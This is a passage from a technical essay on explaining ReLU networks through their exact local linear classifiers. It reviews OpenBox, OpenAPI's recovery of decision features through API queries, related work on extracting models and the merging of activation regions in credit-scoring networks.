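A full list of local classifiers would be hopelessly long for most networks. With $N$ hidden ReLU neurons there are up to $2^N$ activation patterns, and for 300 neurons that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. OpenBox avoids the problem by listing only the regions that contain training data:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Run a training input through the network and record its activation pattern.
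3. If the pattern is new, compute its local classifier and the inequalities that define its region, and add both to the list.
4. Repeat for every training input.

The search takes one forward pass per training input, plus the matrix multiplications for each new pattern. If a later input has a pattern not on the list, the user computes its classifier then. Dong and colleagues call this a "lazy explainable model" because it depends on sample queries.

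This makes the method practical but narrows what the explanation covers. Chu and colleagues set out to interpret a network's overall behaviour, which the full set of local classifiers would do. The list OpenBox produces covers only the regions containing data it was given, so anyone who wants to know how the network would treat unusual inputs has to supply examples of them.

### Three small networks

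Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on three classification problems. The first used 20,000 synthetic points in a plane. The other two used pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale photographs of clothing. One pair was ankle boots and bags, and the other was coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart. Each pair had 8,000 training images and 6,000 test images. The networks for the image problems had eight neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second.

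| Data | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found with non-negative, sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

They attribute the small number of patterns to the way earlier layers constrain later ones, but that is only part of the reason. The synthetic network has layers of 4, 16 and 2 neurons, and $n$ straight lines cut a plane into at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ pieces. The first layer can make at most 11 regions, the second can cut each of those into at most 137, and the third can cut each of those into at most 4. The network could therefore produce at most 6,028 patterns, not four million. In the image networks, the data matter more. If the inputs can be any real numbers, eight hyperplanes in a space of 784 dimensions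 normally produce all 256 on-off combinations in the first layer alone. The training images produced far fewer patterns because photographs of clothes occupy a small part of that space.

Chu and colleagues could draw the regions for the synthetic data. Points with the same pattern filled convex shapes, as the theorem requires, and the tie lines of a few local classifiers joined to form the network's decision boundary. Most regions did not touch the boundary and contained points of only one class. This is a problem for defining an interpretation as the features that define the decision boundary, because the definition excludes the weights in a region away from the boundary, where the classifier's tie line falls outside the region or does not exist. Chu and colleagues say that such classifiers capture what the points of one class have in common. But a classifier's weights show how its scores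 change with the input, and an input can be typical of its class in ways that hardly affect the scores.

### Exactness and consistency against LIME

The comparison with LIME used a sample of 600 test images from each pair of classes, because LIME could not process them all in 24 hours on a desktop computer. It compared the probability implied by each explanation with the network's own probability. OpenBox matched the network on every image. LIME's simplified model was somewhat off for boots and bags and very far off for coats and pullovers, and some of its supposed probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

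OpenBox's match on this test follows from the algebra, so the experiment only confirms that the code was correct. The result for LIME is more informative because it shows that the approximation error can be large even for a network with ten hidden neurons. The error was larger on the harder problem, where someone would be more likely to want an explanation.

Chu and colleagues measured consistency by pairing each image with its nearest neighbour and computing the cosine similarity of their decision features. This is 1 when the two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. OpenBox's similarity was exactly 1 for about half the images, because the image and its neighbour lay in the same region. They report that LIME's similarity was lower on all instances. However, they sorted the two methods' results separately before plotting, so the plot shows that LIME's similarity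 was lower at every rank, but not necessarily on every image.

LIME draws new random samples for each image, so some inconsistency is inevitable and the method is easy to beat on this measure. For the other half of the images, OpenBox also gave the image and its nearest neighbour different explanations. These networks had only a few dozen occupied regions, so neighbours had a good chance of falling in the same one.

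### Changing predictions and explaining mistakes

To test whether the explanations were useful, Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest decision features to zero and measured how much the predicted probability changed and how many images changed label. A better explanation should identify the pixels that matter most, so that removing a few has a large effect. OpenBox beat LIME on both measures for both pairs of classes. Its lead was larger for boots and bags, where nearly all the network's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. These probabilities barely changed when LIME altered an image, so LIME had little variation to fit.

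The result favours exact weights, though removal tests can mislead because blanking out pixels produces images unlike any the network has seen. The test also chooses pixels by their weights alone. Within a region, setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers a class's score by $w_i x_i$, the weight times the pixel's brightness, so blanking a pixel that is already black has no effect however large its weight. Choosing pixels by $w_i x_i$ would have been the natural use of the closed form and would probably have done better.

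Chu and colleagues also used OpenBox to explain four misclassified images. In one, the network labelled a coat a pullover, which they attribute to a mosaic pattern on the cloth that matched more of the pullover's features than the coat's. In another, a pullover's white collar and breast matched the features of a coat, while its dark shoulders and sleeves missed the main features of a pullover. These explanations are plausible, and a developer would want to know them. But the network misclassified about 800 of the 6,000 test images of coats and pullovers, and they discuss only two of these. They also did not test their explanations directly by editing the pattern or the collar to see whether the label changed.

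### Cluttered features and the proposed remedy

The tests so far concern whether explanations are true to the network. Chu and colleagues also wanted explanations to have "a strong semantical meaning", so that a person could easily understand them. Their definition doesn't include this requirement, and the method had difficulty meeting it.

For boots and bags, the decision features highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag, and were about as easy to read as the weights of a logistic regression. But logistic regression classified 99.7% of the test images correctly, against 99.9% for the network, so the task required little beyond linear classification.

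Coats and pullovers were harder to tell apart. Logistic regression reached 83.9% accuracy on the test images, with weights that highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulders of the pullover. The network reached 86.8%, but Chu and colleagues write that its greater accuracy came with "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand". These features came from only one region, the one containing the most images.

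To remedy this, they retrained the network with non-negative and sparse weights, so that no weight could be below zero and training favoured solutions in which most were zero. The features became much clearer, with the collar, breast and shoulders visible again. Test accuracy was 86.7%, only about six more errors in 6,000 images than before.

Non-negative weights help because they prevent cancellation, as Zimmermann and Loho (2026) point out in *Hidden Monotonicity*. In these image networks, up to 16 paths connect each pixel to each class score, each passing through one of eight neurons and then one of two more. If weights can have either sign, a pixel's decision feature is the difference between large positive and negative amounts, and neighbouring pixels can easily have opposite signs. With non-negative weights, every path adds to the score. Sparse weights also remove many of the paths.

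The method came from Chorowski and Zurada (2015), who tested it on handwritten digits and news articles in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*. They argued that people understand a complex structure by relating it to simpler, more isolated concepts, and they wanted networks whose intermediate layers would represent such concepts. Chu and colleagues used the same constraint for a somewhat different reason, to make a network readable from its inputs.

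One might expect the constraint to cost a great deal of accuracy. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that if no weight is negative, each output can only stay the same or rise as the inputs rise. A network with a single output then cannot compute XOR, where the answer must go from 0 to 1 and back to 0. They say that the same limits extend to problems with several classes, but this is not so if the network chooses the class with the highest score. Take these two scores:

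$$s_A = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad s_B = 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.5$$

Every weight is non-negative, but the network still computes XOR, predicting class B at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and class A at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither class's score falls as an input rises, but the difference between the scores can. Zimmermann and Loho use the same idea to write any ReLU network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights. These two networks use maxout units, so they are also piecewise linear.

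This explains how the constrained network could stay accurate, but it also limits what we can learn from its clear pictures. The constraint makes each class's row of weights non-negative, but the decision depends only on the differences between rows, so a bright collar favours a coat over a pullover only if it raises the coat score more than the pullover score. Sparsity probably helps, because weights that two classes share add to the penalty without affecting the decision between them.

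It also explains why the logistic regressions with the same constraint did so badly on coats and pullovers. Their accuracy was 69.8%, or 79.1% when Chu and colleagues swapped the labels. A two-class logistic regression has a single row of weights, so if those weights must be non-negative, no pixel can lower the score of the positive class. The network had two rows, so it didn't have this restriction, and the two regressions were not a fair baseline.

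### Nearly all the images in one region

Chu and colleagues examined the regions of the constrained networks. For coats and pullovers, one region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, or 98.4%. The next two held 42 and 18, and the other 15 regions together held 66. For boots and bags, one region held all but 12 of the 8,000 images.

They found this surprising and compared it to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. But their figures suggest that most of the network's lead over logistic regression came from finding a better *linear* classifier, not from dividing up the images. The main region's classifier labelled 89.4% of its 7,874 images correctly, or about 7,040. If it were applied to all 8,000 training images and got the other 126 wrong, it would still score 88%. Logistic regression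 scored 84.7% on the same images, so the better linear classifier accounts for at least three points of the network's lead of nearly five. Logistic regression does not directly minimise the number of errors, so it can miss the most accurate linear classifier, but a gap of that size may also reflect how they trained it.

The constraint itself seems to be why so many images share a region. In the unconstrained networks, only about half the images got the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, which would be very unlikely if nearly all of them were in one region. The constraint probably has this effect because pixel brightnesses are never negative, so with non-negative weights a first-layer neuron's weighted sum can't fall below its bias. If the bias is positive, the neuron is always on, and a neuron that never changes state creates no regions. *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie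 architecture in neural circuits* describes a related effect, in which non-negative weights left many hidden neurons permanently inactive and slightly reduced accuracy.

Because so few regions are occupied, the second half of an OpenBox explanation, which describes the region's boundaries, adds little. After redundant inequalities are removed, two define the main region for boots and bags. Chu and colleagues found that the region-boundary features of one look like an ankle boot and those of the other like a bag, and they conclude that such features are easy to understand. But 7,988 of the 8,000 images satisfy both inequalities, so learning that a picture is enough like a boot and enough like a bag to be in this region tells someone almost nothing about that picture. Chu and colleagues also noticed that the region-boundary features resembled the decision features, and attributed this to correlation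 between neurons. Some resemblance is unavoidable in a network with only two neurons in its last hidden layer, since each class's decision features are a weighted sum of those two neurons' region-boundary features.

The remedy therefore weakens the claim it was meant to support. The unconstrained network for coats and pullovers fully met the definition of an interpretable model, yet its authors still found its features hard to read. Changing the network made them readable, but the changed network was so close to linear that one classifier covered nearly every image. That is a good result for anyone who needs a model for coats and pullovers, but it provides little evidence that exact decision features can explain a network that really depends on many regions. The authors also judged for themselves, by looking at the pictures, that some features were clearer than others, and they did not test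 whether those features helped other people understand the network better.

### Later work on readable weights

Others have since drawn the same lesson, that the weights have to be made readable during training. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, note that the weights obtained by rewriting a ReLU network do not generally line up with the input in a meaningful way. They use a different kind of unit, the B-cos transform, whose output is

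$$\lVert x \rVert \; |\cos(x, w)|^{B} \; \operatorname{sgn}(\cos(x, w))$$

Here $w$ has length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81 times the input's length, while a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.09 times that length. A unit can produce a large output only if its weights resemble its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data. Because there are no biases, the features' contributions add up to the whole score.

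Groß and colleagues report better explanations than rival methods gave, with small losses in accuracy, on networks that classify graphs such as molecules. However, the weights in these networks change continuously with the input. They are exact for that input, but no region of other inputs shares them, so the explanations lose the consistency that OpenBox had within each region. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pre-trained language models to the same form, using much less computation than training them from scratch.

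Sparsity has had a similar revival. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights at zero. The part of such a model needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of comparable quality. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. However, these weights connect internal parts of the model rather than acting on its raw inputs.

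Three of the five people who wrote the 2018 paper also moved on from explaining one region at a time. In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021) wrote that interpretations from both OpenBox and LIME apply only to "a very small neighbourhood", and so cannot be reused for many images. They looked instead for a few linear boundaries that enclose as many similar images as possible, such as a large group of dogs with no cats among them. To make the search practical, they sampled the boundaries and allowed some images of other classes inside. They also drew the boundaries in the space of the network's last convolutional layer, where the weights no longer refer to pixels, and used heat maps to show people what the boundaries meant.

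## Recovering the exact decision features from outputs alone

OpenBox needs the network's weights. Outside auditors and customers seldom have them, because companies offer many models only through an API, which takes an input and returns the model's output. In 2019, Cong and colleagues presented OpenAPI, a method that doesn't need the weights. It computes the exact decision features of a piecewise linear model from the class probabilities that the model returns for a few thousand chosen inputs.

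### Solving for the weights

Within one region, the log-ratio of two class probabilities is the linear function $D_{c,c'} \cdot x + B_{c,c'}$, where $D_{c,c'}$ is the difference between the two classes' weights and $B_{c,c'}$ is the difference between their biases. Someone who sends $x$ to the API knows $x$ and both probabilities. The unknowns are the $d$ entries of $D_{c,c'}$, one for each input feature, and $B_{c,c'}$. Each query gives one equation, so $d + 1$ queries are enough if all the points lie in the same region and the equations are linearly independent.

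OpenAPI builds its equations from the input itself and random points in a small box around it. Cong and colleagues prove that $d + 1$ of these equations are independent with probability 1, because a random point has zero probability of falling in the flat, lower-dimensional set through the earlier points. The API returns the probabilities of all classes at once, so the same queries work for every pair of classes. With ten classes, OpenAPI solves nine systems of equations and averages the nine lists of weights.

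But $d + 1$ independent equations in $d + 1$ unknowns always have a solution, even when the points come from several regions. The solution is then a meaningless mixture of several classifiers, and the mistake cannot be detected from the solution alone.

### One extra point

OpenAPI therefore samples one more point, which gives $d + 2$ equations. If all the points share a local classifier, that classifier satisfies every equation. Otherwise, with probability 1, the system has no solution.

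To see why, suppose that the system has a solution but one sampled point obeys a different classifier. The other $d + 1$ points already fix the solution, whatever the odd point happens to be. The odd point would then have to fall exactly where two different linear functions are equal. Such places form a hyperplane at most, and a point drawn at random from a box has zero probability of landing on it. A consistent system therefore gives the right weights with probability 1. (The input being explained is not a random draw from the box, so for that point the proof assumes that inputs come from a continuous distribution.)

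When the system has no solution, OpenAPI discards the sample, halves the box's edge length and draws new points. The edge length starts at 1, the full range of a pixel's brightness. Unless the input lies exactly on the boundary of a region, a small enough box around it fits inside its region, so the halving eventually succeeds.

In a model with one feature and two classes, let the log-ratio be $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $5 - 3x$ beyond. At the input $x = 0.8$, the true weight is 2. The method uses two points to determine a line and a third to check it.

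| Round | Box | Point | Probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.832 | 1.6 |
| 1 | | 1.2 | 0.802 | 1.4 |
| 1 | | 0.4 | 0.690 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.8 | 0.832 | 1.6 |
| 2 | | 0.6 | 0.769 | 1.2 |
| 2 | | 0.9 | 0.858 | 1.8 |

In the first round, the points 0.8 and 1.2 lie on opposite sides of the region edge at 1. The line through them is $2 - 0.5x$, so stopping at two points would give a weight of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. At 0.4 this line gives 1.8, but the measured log-ratio is 0.8, so OpenAPI rejects the sample. In the second round, the points 0.8 and 0.6 give the line $2x$, which correctly predicts 1.8 at 0.9, so OpenAPI accepts the weight of 2. The second box still extends past the edge, but neither of the new points falls there.

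With many features, the sampled points rarely all share the same classifier. For an image of 784 pixels, all 785 sampled points must share the image's classifier. If 99.9% of the box lay in the image's region and the rest had a different classifier, a round would succeed 46% of the time. At 99%, about one round in 2,700 would succeed.

### Accuracy and cost on images

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They used two types of model. The first was a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 neurons, much larger than the ten-neuron networks in the OpenBox experiments. It correctly classified 97.1% of the test digits and 86.5% of the test clothing images. The second was a logistic model tree, a decision tree with a logistic regression at each leaf. They explained the models' predictions on 1,000 test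 images from each dataset and compared the results with the true decision features, which they computed with OpenBox for the network and read directly from the leaves of the tree.

OpenAPI came closest to the true features in every case, and none of the samples it accepted crossed into another region. The other methods sampled at a fixed distance from the image. One of them, ZOO, estimates slopes from pairs of nearby points. At a distance of 0.0001, ZOO's samples never left the region on the tree, but on the network they crossed into another region for 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits. A well-chosen fixed distance would therefore work for nearly every image, but OpenAPI can also identify the exceptions.

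To explain the network, OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds per clothing image and 10.8 per digit. For the tree, it needed 6.0 and 8.6. Each round takes 785 new queries, so explaining one of the network's outputs takes roughly 8,100 queries for clothing and 8,500 for digits. OpenAPI computes the answer from the last 785 alone, because the earlier queries only show that the box was too big.

The number of queries per round grows linearly with the number of features. A credit model with 20 numerical features would need 21 queries a round, or about 210 for ten rounds, which an auditor could easily make. Cong and colleagues say OpenAPI also covers image classifiers such as VGG and ResNet. But a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 features, so ten rounds would take 1.5 million queries, and each system of equations would have about 23 billion coefficients.

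### Rounding and small boxes

The guarantee assumes exact probabilities. If the API in the one-feature example rounded them to two decimals, it would return 0.83, 0.77 and 0.86 in the second round. These no longer fit a single line exactly, so OpenAPI would reject a good sample and go on halving. By the seventh round at the latest, the box would be so small that every point in it gets 0.83. OpenAPI would then accept a weight of zero, because it solves those equations consistently. Allowing a small mismatch would keep the good sample, but would also accept samples that cross an edge where the weights change only slightly.

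*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) had already used equations of this kind to copy simpler models, and rounding did less harm there. Rounding the probabilities to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from class labels alone. A linear classifier has only one region, so the queries can be far apart, which makes the differences between outputs large compared with the rounding.

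OpenAPI has to work with points close together. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scalar Probes* that if each output can be wrong by up to $\eta$, a slope measured over a distance $h$ can be wrong by up to $2\eta/h$. A smaller box is more likely to fit inside the region but makes this error larger. Saturation adds to the problem because when the model is almost certain of a class, softmax gives nearly the same probabilities for every nearby input. Cong and colleagues found that the fixed-distance methods became less accurate again at a distance of 0.00000001, and acknowledge that extremely small distances hurt every method. OpenAPI mostly avoids this because it starts with a large box and stops at the first consistent sample.

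How well a same-region test works depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Abad and colleagues used a different test from OpenAPI's. Their test stretches a line segment for as long as the slopes at its end still match. They tried it on networks with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. With 64-bit numbers, none of 14,400 accepted segments crossed a region edge. With 32-bit numbers, 44% of accepted segments did on networks trained on MNIST. Any such test needs a threshold below which a mismatch counts as none, so the "probability 1" claim applies to exact arithmetic, not to an API that runs at low precision. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that even rounding of about one part in ten billion can defeat a recovery method that takes very small steps, though larger steps tolerate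 coarser rounding.

The inputs must also be precise. By the tenth round, the edge of the box is 1/512, so each sampled pixel differs from the original by less than half a grey level. An API that accepted only ordinary image files, with 256 grey levels, would convert every sampled point back to the original image. Features that must be whole numbers, such as the number of loans an applicant has taken out, cause the same problem.

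### The missing region edges

Even when it works perfectly, OpenAPI returns only the weights, while an OpenBox explanation also includes the region's inequalities. At (0, 0) in the three-neuron network, where only the inequalities explain the decision, OpenAPI would return two weights of zero. The size of the final box gives only a rough idea of how far the weights apply.

Someone who can only query a network can recover an edge between two regions by measuring the classifier on each side. Once Abad and colleagues have found a point on the edge, they do this with $d + 1$ points in each region, or 1,570 queries in total for 784 inputs. Neighbouring classifiers give the same output along their shared edge, so setting their difference to zero gives the edge's equation. In the three-neuron network, subtracting $3 - x_1 + x_2$ from $7 - 3x_1 - x_2$ leaves $4 - 2x_1 - 2x_2$, which is zero exactly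 where $h_2$ switches on.

Finding all the edges of a region this way takes many queries. The network that Cong and colleagues tested has 484 hidden neurons, so a region can have up to 484 edges. Measuring the classifier beyond each of them could take 380,000 queries, not counting the search for the edges. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) describes a method that gives a weaker result. It uses queries to certify, with a stated probability, an area around the input in which a given explanation remains accurate enough.

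### Recovering the whole network

Cong and colleagues left reverse engineering the whole model to future work, but others had already begun it. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that someone who receives exact gradients can rebuild a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using a number of queries that does not depend on how many inputs the network has. With outputs alone, the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A company that publishes exact gradients as explanations therefore lets others copy its model with fewer queries than if it published only predictions.

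*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) extended recovery to deeper networks under certain assumptions. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, which has 100,480 weights and biases. The recovery took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The researchers assumed they knew the network's layout, could send it any input and received its raw output in 64-bit precision.

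Three million queries would be enough for about 350 OpenAPI explanations of digits, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Someone with a good copy of the network can run OpenBox on it to get the region edges as well as the weights, with no further queries. OpenAPI therefore needs fewer queries for a handful of explanations, but copying the network needs fewer for thousands.

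For several years, exact recovery worked only on shallow networks. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Deep*, report that earlier attacks could barely recover the first three layers of networks trained on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their attack consistently recovered at least eight layers, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

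OpenAPI cannot work with APIs that return only the predicted class, because it has no probabilities to compare. Other researchers had proposed a way to recover networks from labels alone with a polynomial number of queries, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the number could grow exponentially with depth. In networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some neurons were on for almost every random input, and finding an input that switches them off could take that many queries. They propose a method that handles such neurons. These neurons matter less for explaining predictions, because their effect is part of every local classifier.

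Some networks have weights that no number of queries could determine. Grillo and Montúfar construct ReLU networks that have no superfluous neurons but whose weights can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without changing any output. All versions of such a network have the same decision features, so someone who can only query the network could still recover those features exactly.

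## The view that the exact description must first be simplified

Chu and colleagues made their coat-and-pullover features readable by retraining the network. Sudjianto and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, instead leave the trained network unchanged and simplify its exact list of local classifiers. They think a usable explanation consists of a few linear models, each supported by enough data.

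The banking background helps to explain this view. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, describe guidance in which US supervisors expected banks to evaluate whether a model is conceptually sound. For a lending model, this includes checking that its features have the effects lenders expect (e.g. that a lower credit score raises the predicted risk of default). Statisticians also often divide customers into segments and fit a separate regression to each. A ReLU network divides its inputs into segments automatically, and Sudjianto and Zhang think it is easier to interpret when it has fewer segments.

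### Reading many local classifiers together

Aletheia, a toolkit built by Sudjianto and colleagues, finds the occupied regions as OpenBox does, by running the training records through the network. It then offers several ways to view the local classifiers together.

A local linear profile shows the effect of one feature across regions. For each region $P$, Aletheia draws the line

$$\hat w_j^{P}\,(x_j - \bar x_j^{P})$$

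where $\hat w_j^{P}$ is the region's weight for feature $j$ and $\bar x_j^{P}$ is the feature's average among the region's training records. In a network that predicted defaults on home loans, the profiles sloped downwards for the borrower's FICO score, a common US credit score, and upwards for the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Both slopes agree with what lenders expect.

Joint importance reduces each feature to one number. It squares the feature's weight in every region, multiplies by the region's number of training records $n_P$, and adds up the results:

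$$\mathrm{JI}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_P n_P\,\bigl(\hat w_j^{P}\bigr)^2$$

The constant $T$ makes the shares of all the features and the bias add up to 1. Squaring discards the signs, so the shares don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Suppose that 100 records fell in each of two regions of the three-neuron network, the ones with scores $7 - 3x_1 - x_2$ and $3 - x_1 + x_2$. The shares would be 14% for $x_1$, 3% for $x_2$ and 83% for the bias. The share of $x_2$ would be the same if its weight were +1 in both regions, although its weight is actually −1 in the first and +1 in the second. The shares also depend on the units of each feature, so they mean little unless the features have similar scales. The profiles keep the signs, so they are safer to use than the shares.

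Aletheia also reports how many training records each region holds and how well its local classifier ranks them, measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every defaulter above every non-defaulter has an AUC of 1. If a region contains only defaulters or only non-defaulters, the AUC is undefined because there are no pairs to compare.

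The toolkit computes each local classifier's AUC twice, once on its own region and once on all the training records. The second AUC shows how the classifier would perform outside its region. Sudjianto and colleagues tried this on synthetic points arranged in two concentric circles, where the correct boundary is a circle. The largest region's classifier had an AUC of 0.74 on its own points and 0.50 on all of them. This is expected because a straight line that fits one side of a circle does not fit the other side.

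In the home-loan network, by contrast, the classifier from one region of 155 loans had an AUC of only 0.58 there but 0.82 on all the loans. Sudjianto and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of credit data and called it "extraordinary extrapolation strength". A plainer explanation is that borrowers in the same region tend to resemble one another, so they are harder for any model to rank than a mixed group. Even so, the fact that one classifier ranks all the borrowers this well suggests that the network may not need so many classifiers.

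### Nearly one region per borrower

The second set of credit data came from a public challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO and had 9,871 records with 35 features. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons on roughly 7,900 of these records. The training records fell into 7,423 regions, so most borrowers were alone in their region and shared their explanation with no other borrower in the training data. Of these regions, 98.2% contained only one record or only one class. The share was 84.9% for the circles network, which had 530 regions, and 52.9% for a smaller network that predicted house prices in Boston.

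Chu and colleagues had promised identical explanations to inputs in the same region. When almost nobody shares a region, that promise is nearly empty.

Sudjianto and colleagues also call the classifiers from such small regions unreliable. A regression fitted to one borrower would be worthless, but these classifiers all come from the same network weights, which training adjusted using every record. The classifier of a one-record region therefore describes the network as correctly as any other. However, the region has too little data to show whether, for example, a higher credit score goes with a lower risk there. The number of records in a region matters when the explanation is meant to describe borrowers as well as the network, as it is for a bank that checks a model against lending experience.

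More recent experiments found few training examples per region even in much smaller networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) keeps the exact classifiers without merging them. One of its networks sorted emails into spam and non-spam using 57 features and had only 28 hidden neurons. The roughly 3,700 training emails occupied 1,981 regions. The roughly 920 test emails reached 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. Each of those 235 regions held at least one test email, so at least a quarter of the test emails got an explanation that no training example in the same region supported.

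A large dataset can make up for this. Barua and colleagues trained a network of the same design on about 200,000 health-survey records. The records occupied 1,456 regions, with an average of about 140 records per region.

### The merging algorithm

Aletheia's remedy is to combine regions that are close together and have similar classifiers:

1. Compute the centre of each region, which is the average of its training records.
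2. Link each region to the regions with the nearest centres. The number of links per region starts at about 1% of the number of regions.
3. Treat each region as a cluster, then repeatedly merge the linked clusters whose weights and biases are most similar, until $K$ clusters remain. A search over values from 1 to 20 chooses $K$.
4. Absorb every cluster with too few records, say 30 or fewer, into the nearest large one.
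5. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the records in each cluster, with a penalty on large weights if there are many features.

The links in step 2 prevent the algorithm from merging two similar classifiers that apply to very different borrowers. Each merged region is a union of convex polytopes, so it need not be convex, and a single list of inequalities may no longer describe it.

To classify a new borrower, the merged model runs the borrower's data through the original network to get an activation pattern. A lookup table then gives the cluster for that pattern, and the cluster's regression makes the prediction. If the pattern did not occur in training, the algorithm uses the nearest known regions.

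Sudjianto and colleagues can simplify further by "flattening" the result into a new network with one hidden layer and one neuron per cluster. Each neuron starts with the weights of one cluster's regression, and training then adjusts them. However, several neurons can be on at once, so an input's score may combine several regressions, and the new network has its own regions.

### When merging costs accuracy

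They repeated the whole procedure 100 times on each of four datasets, and the table gives averages on test data. The "chirp wave" is a synthetic curve that oscillates faster towards one end.

| Data | Measure | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit records | AUC, higher is better | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 1.55 |
| Concentric circles | AUC, higher is better | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 9.38 |
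| Boston house prices | squared error, lower is better | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 3.95 |
| Chirp wave | squared error, lower is better | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 0.0839 | 10.28 |

Merging did not hurt performance on the credit records. The gain of 0.005 was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions, which was about 0.009. The average number of clusters was 1.55, so the algorithm must often have merged all the regions into one, as it did with the network that had 7,423 regions. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is too complicated for these data and that a logistic regression captures all the patterns. This is valuable to know, but it is more a reason to discard the network than an explanation of it.

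The loss was substantial on the circles and the chirp wave, which are curved. The error on the chirp wave rose by about half. Merging therefore works best where most of the network's regions were unnecessary.

The home-loan network was smaller, with two hidden layers of five neurons and 55 features. It had 62 regions, 14 of which held a single record or a single class. Merging reduced them to three:

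| Merged region | Training records | Share that defaulted | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | FICO score, loan relative to house value |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | whether the borrower is behind on payments |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | whether the loan began before or after the financial crisis |

The best argument for the method is that a banker would recognise these groups immediately. The merged model had a test AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.832 for the network. However, Sudjianto and colleagues report 0.843 for the network elsewhere in their paper, and merging did not improve on that figure.

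The reported results give some reason to doubt the division into three groups. The middle group's regression, applied to every training record, ranked the borrowers as well (AUC 0.854) as all three regressions together (0.853). The high-quality group contained only about 32 defaulters, which is very few for a regression with 55 features. That regression had an AUC of 0.987 on the group's own 219 loans but 0.736 on all the training records, so it probably fitted some chance patterns in those loans. The finding about the financial crisis may be true, but it is based on little data, which is the problem that merging was meant to solve.

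Sudjianto and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the merged weights. In the largest merged region of the circles data, the weight of the first feature was 4.36, with a 95% interval from 2.80 to 5.92. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the groups as fixed in advance, although the same data trained the network and shaped the groups.

### What a merged model explains

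Sudjianto and colleagues describe the merged models as giving "exact and consistent" interpretability. The weights describe the merged model exactly, but that model differs from the network. The fifth step fits each regression to the borrowers' actual outcomes rather than to the network's predictions, so nothing in that step keeps the new weights close to the network's.

Two equally accurate models can still lead to different decisions. Suppose that borrowers A and B default while C and D repay. One model ranks them A, C, B, D from most to least risky, and another ranks them B, C, A, D. Each model ranks the defaulter as riskier in three of the four pairs of defaulter and non-defaulter, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But a bank that refused only the riskiest applicant would refuse A under the first model and B under the second, and the reasons for the refusal would differ too.

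To call the merged model an explanation of the network, one would have to compare their predictions for each borrower and show that they usually agree. Sudjianto and colleagues report only how well each model predicts outcomes. To summarize the network, one could change the last step and fit the regressions to the network's own scores. The result would be an approximation, as with LIME, but every borrower would belong to a definite group, and one could state the average error in each group.

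The network still decides which group a borrower belongs to, so a borrower who asks why the bank used the low-quality regression can get the answer only from the original 62 regions.

### Replacing the network

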